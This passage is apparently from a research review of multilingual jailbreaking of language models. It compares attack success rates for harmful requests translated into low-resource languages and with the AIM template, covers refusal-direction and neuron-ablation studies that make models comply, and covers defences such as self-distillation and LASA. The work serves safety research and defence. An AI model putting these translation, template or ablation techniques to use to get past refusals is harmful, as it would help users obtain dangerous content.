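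The safest comparison is between the two October studies, on plain requests translated into one language at a time. Both used gpt-4-0613 with settings that minimise randomness, and they share five languages besides English. Their rates in Bengali were 13.3% and 12.7%. The results are also close in English, Mandarin, Italian and Arabic, but differ more in Thai, at 10.4% and 5.1%. This is good agreement for studies with different prompts and judges. It suggests that the choice of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani is the main reason the 79% is so much higher than anything in MultiJail's unintentional scenario. Under the same any-language rule, GPT-4's rate for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese together was only 22.9%.

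The two studies no longer agree when a template is used. AIM with English requests succeeded against the same version of GPT-4 55.8% of the time in one study and 28.3% in the other. Language doesn't explain the difference, so prompts and scoring can evidently change a result by a factor of two.

Xu and colleagues' ASRs cannot be compared with either study's figures, because they measure the share of replies that lack a refusal. In a side test of Vicuna by Deng and colleagues, unsafe replies fell from 57% in English to 29% in low-resource languages, while invalid replies rose from 5% to 62%. Counting every reply not labelled safe would have produced a rise instead, from 62% to 91%. The rise in ASR that Xu's team saw for Vicuna may likewise come partly from invalid replies, though their version of the model, prompts and languages were mostly different. Souly and colleagues found the same bias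 more generally when they compared nine automatic scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases exaggerated success the most, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yong et al.'s 79.04% for GPT-4 is for plain requests in four low-resource languages, so it isn't comparable with Deng et al.'s 79.05%, which is for requests with AIM in nine languages of all resource levels. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) make a related mistake in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They contrast the low rates they found for plain translated requests with a 2023 rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, and conclude that newer models resist translation much better. But the 2023 figure comes from the intentional scenario, with AIM in front of every question. The matching figure for plain requests is 7.94%, which was already too low to fall by much.

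## Why refusal weakens outside English, and how newer models do

### Two explanations and where they differ

The name "cognitive overload" implies that the effort of processing an unfamiliar language keeps a model from checking whether a request is harmful. Yong's team favoured the main rival explanation, failed transfer, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in English and the same requests in another language do not trigger the refusal.

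Under both explanations, refusal should be weakest in the languages a model handles worst, so attack success rate (ASR) by language can't show which one is right. Xu and colleagues did not measure cognitive load, and the three languages they rank farthest from English also differ from it in script, training data and translation quality.

The explanations differ on what should restore refusal. If overload is the cause, refusal should return when processing gets easier, and extra load should weaken it even in English. If failed transfer is the cause, the mechanism for refusing still works, so refusal should return as soon as something triggers it, even if the language is as hard to process as before.

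### The refusal direction

Researchers can test this on open models by looking at their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. A refusal direction is a pattern in these numbers that precedes refusal. The usual way to find it is to average the activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

r = mean activation (harmful prompts) − mean activation (harmless prompts)

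Any new prompt then gets a score for how far its activations point along r. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction helps cause refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025 Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that a direction taken from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. This was early evidence for a shared mechanism, but it did not explain why the mechanism so often stays inactive.

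### Evidence from inside the models

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Aya Expanse (8B) in 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by resource level. They paired each of 385 AdvBench requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length. For plain translations, Llama's ASR rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lowest two.

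They then trained probes, simple classifiers that see only a model's activations, to tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the AUC was at least 0.85, even where the models usually complied with the harmful prompts. The activations still carried information about harm, but they did not reach far enough along the refusal direction. Ifebi and her co-authors found no case in which the harm signal was adequate and refusal still failed. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but gets too little input.

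In Yoruba and Zulu, both in the lowest tier, the probes' accuracy instead fell close to chance in the late layers, which suggests that the models partly failed to detect the harm.

The behavioural figures share a weakness with Xu's, because any reply that the judging program did not label a refusal counted as a success. The study also did not try to restore refusal in these languages by changing the activations it observed.

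In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 (7B), Gemma 2 (9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones to some degree.

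Aziz and his co-authors computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it to every language they tested. In most languages, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85, including some where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, as if the scale had shifted. Adding more of the direction restored refusal in many cases, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

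Based on this finding, they used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language to reset the threshold at which a prompt counts as harmful. They then added the direction to prompts above the threshold and removed it from those below. Refusal of harmful low-resource prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This result is hard to explain by overload, because the method did not make the languages easier to process. In Qwen, two-thirds of the remaining failures were prompts that the method correctly flagged but the model still answered.

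The two studies' results differ for Yoruba, which Aziz's team could still decode. Aziz's team measured in the middle layers, while the other study's probes failed in the late ones. The team's 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts also weren't matched pairs, so differences in topic may have made the task easier.

A third study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), asks how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They computed a direction r for English and another for each language L, and measured how far L's direction extends along the English one:

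retained signal = (r_English · r_L) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

A value of 100% would mean that harmful content moves the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. For literal translations in Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, the value was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The signal was similarly weak when native speakers rewrote the prompts to fit local culture.

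A retained signal of a few percent is compatible with the high AUCs Aziz's team found, because even a small shift can separate two groups if the prompts within each group have similar scores. A negative value is harder to reconcile with those AUCs, since it means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. The English direction may transfer less well than one pooled from ten languages.

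Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the activations before any safety check occurs. Processing difficulty could therefore still be a cause.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, have more direct evidence of shared machinery. They picked the neurons that responded most strongly to unsafe prompts in each of several languages, then kept only those picked in every language. These made up about 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen 3 (8B). Switching them off raised the average ASR in six languages from 16.4% to 69.1%, whereas switching off an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 17.6%. The results were similar in Llama 3.1 (8B). Bengali was the lowest-resource of the six languages, so the result may not extend to languages with fewer resources, like Yoruba.

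Together, these studies support failed transfer better than overload as an explanation. Difficulty with the language still matters, because a model that barely understands a request can detect little of the harm in it. But that differs from a safety check running out of capacity, and none of these studies measured that capacity. A direct test would keep the language fixed, add a demanding but harmless task, and see whether refusal weakens. The evidence comes from models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

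### Does word order matter?

The most direct test is *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety*, published in December 2025 by Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual AI evaluation. Analysts translated prompts into 78 low-resource languages and collected more than 210,000 replies from ten models. Safety varied with language family, with the odds of an unsafe reply 60–90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. A language's usual order of subject, verb and object had no meaningful effect.

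Because all 78 languages are low-resource, the comparison partly separates the effect of word order from that of the amount of training text, which Xu's charts could not do. But basic word order is a much cruder measure than Xu's distance, which combines 52 features. Welo Data also has a commercial interest in finding safety gaps, and its article does not name the ten models.

The refusal rates published by Aziz and colleagues allow a small independent check of whether word order affects refusal. Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba normally put the verb before its object, as English does, while Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala put it after. On average, the three models refused 48% of harmful prompts in the first group and 40% in the second. Without Amharic, the gap shrinks to 2 points, so any effect of word order here is probably small.

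Script may matter more, but the evidence is shaky. When Ifebi and colleagues spelled Korean prompts in Latin letters, Aya's ASR rose from 14% to 98%, although the words and their order stayed the same. But the same procedure cut Qwen's ASR from 75% to 0% in Yoruba and from 90% to 0% in Scottish Gaelic. Both languages already use the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should have changed little beyond accents. This looks like a fault in the data, which makes the Korean result less trustworthy too.

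### Newer models

The newest model in Xu's paper dates from November 2023. Since then, the gap between languages has shrunk greatly in the leading commercial models, at least on the best-known test.

An appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of national-security prompts in English and Korean, repeats the MultiJail experiment with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. It compares the rate of unsafe replies in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the two rates were within 1 point of each other. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had slightly lower rates in the low-resource languages, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. In 2023, the same comparison gave a gap of about 7 points for GPT-4 and 11 for ChatGPT.

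This is strong evidence of progress, but MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its prompts or similar ones. Its low-resource languages are also not the hardest cases, since GPT-4 in 2023 was far more vulnerable in Zulu and Scots Gaelic than in Bengali.

Marx and Dunaiski did include Zulu, along with Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans. They tested seven models from five companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so they were already dated when the study appeared in May 2026. Plain translated requests rarely drew harmful replies. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

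English still had the lowest rate in every model. The difference between languages was not statistically significant, but 47 prompts could easily be too few to detect a modest difference.

The models were much more vulnerable in longer conversations, including in English. The average rate of harmful replies was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa, so the lower rates in those languages are not a sign of better safety training.

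Other results show that the gap has not closed everywhere. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the ASR of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better in Yoruba than in English. Aya 101 had an ASR 35 points lower in Yoruba, but only because it understood so little of the language. In late 2025, Welo Data found that unsafe replies were up to 25 points more frequent in other languages than in English. It tested 78 languages, compared with MultiJail's nine, which may explain much of the contrast with the near-zero gaps in the leading models.

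### The defences Xu did not test

Xu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that existing defences do little to mitigate the harm from cognitive overload, but their defence results on AdvBench leave out foreign languages. Even for the two attacks covered, the conclusion is too sweeping, because the effect of placing sample refusals before the request depends on the model. Under effect-to-cause reasoning, two samples cut ChatGPT's ASR from 88.3% to 42.6%, and one cut Llama-2-13B-chat's from 43.5% to zero. With veiled expressions, however, one sample raised Guanaco-7B's ASR from 47.9% to 88.8%.

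A later comparison by Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, gives some idea of how well a prompt-based defence works in other languages. They tested one called Self-Defense, which is unrelated to the fine-tuning method of the same name from Deng's team. It barely changed the average ASR of Qwen 3 (8B) on MultiJail, which went from 21.7% to 22.4%. For Llama 3 (8B), the average fell from 21.2% to 15.6%, but the rate in Thai rose from 10.8% to 42.5%.

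### Transferring English refusals to other languages

Most newer remedies retrain the model or alter its activations. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and sorted the methods into three groups: better training data, new training objectives, and changes to the model's internals. Qin and colleagues propose Multilingual Self-Distillation, which changes the training objective. It needs translated questions but no sample answers in any language.

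Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, which must not reveal how a detective novel ends, withholds the ending in English but reveals it in Bengali.

1. The developers make two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the Bengali question.
2. The teacher sees the Bengali question and its English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. This makes it likely to refuse.
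3. One of the copies writes an answer. In the "on-policy" version of the method it is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
4. At each point in the answer, the developers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the next word or word fragment. They adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The adjustment is largest where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, which tends to be at the words that decide whether the answer is a refusal. The teacher itself never changes.

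On-policy training lowered Llama 3's average ASR on MultiJail to 2.0% when the teacher was given both the English question and the instruction, compared with 7.0% for the English question alone and 8.0% for the instruction alone. This fits the failed-transfer explanation, because the teacher has more text to process than the student and still refuses more reliably. A defender of the overload explanation could reply that the English version makes the request easier to understand.

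### Aligning meaning across languages

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, start from the observation that a model's middle layers organise text more by meaning than by language. At those layers, the same question in English and Swahili produces similar activations. Their method attaches the safety check there:

1. They feed the model the same questions in many languages and measure, at each layer, how tightly the activations cluster by question and how tightly by language. They choose the layer where clustering by question exceeds clustering by language the most. In Llama 3.1 (8B) this is layer 14 of 32.
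2. They train a small classifier to read that layer and label each request harmful or benign.
3. They fine-tune the model to take the classifier's output into account when it answers, so that a "harmful" signal leads to a refusal.

The table compares the two methods' ASR on MultiJail, in percent, before and after training. The averages cover ten languages, and neither method used Swahili in training.

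| Method and model | Training languages | Average ASR | ASR in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation (on-policy), Llama 3 (8B) | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | 21.2 → 2.0 | 69.5 → 4.1 |
| Self-distillation (off-policy), Qwen 3 (8B) | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | 21.7 → 9.9 | 94.9 → 63.8 |
| LASA, Llama 3.1 (8B) | English, Chinese, Korean | 21.0 → 1.7 | 46 → 8 |
| LASA, Qwen 2.5 (7B) | English, Chinese, Korean | 12.5 → 2.5 | 56 → 13 |

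Qwen 3's 63.8% attack success rate in Swahili mostly reflects invalid replies, which Qin and colleagues count as successful attacks. Invalid replies account for 57.1 percentage points, and only 6.7% of the replies were unsafe. The model had learned to reason safely in English but could not write a usable answer in Swahili.

Their method also did little damage to general ability. After on-policy training, Llama 3 scored the same as before on multilingual exam questions and slightly better on school mathematics. But these tests provide little evidence about whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics, which was the problem with Llama 2.

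LASA is most usefully compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same three languages. Six standard methods nearly eliminated Qwen 2.5's harmful replies in English but left its ASR in Swahili at 44–57%. Yang and colleagues also tested translated prompts from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Across both collections, LASA reduced Llama 3.1's average ASR from 24.7% to 2.8%, though the rate on HarmBench was still 16% in Swahili and 17% in Bengali.

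The classifier's layer also mattered. With the classifier at the final layer, where activations again group by language, the average ASR was 8.0%, worse than the best standard method.

The classifier works less well when a request's meaning is only implied. For emoji prompts that a reader has to decipher, LASA reduced the attack success rate from 33% to 11%, while ORPO, a standard method, reduced it to 4%.
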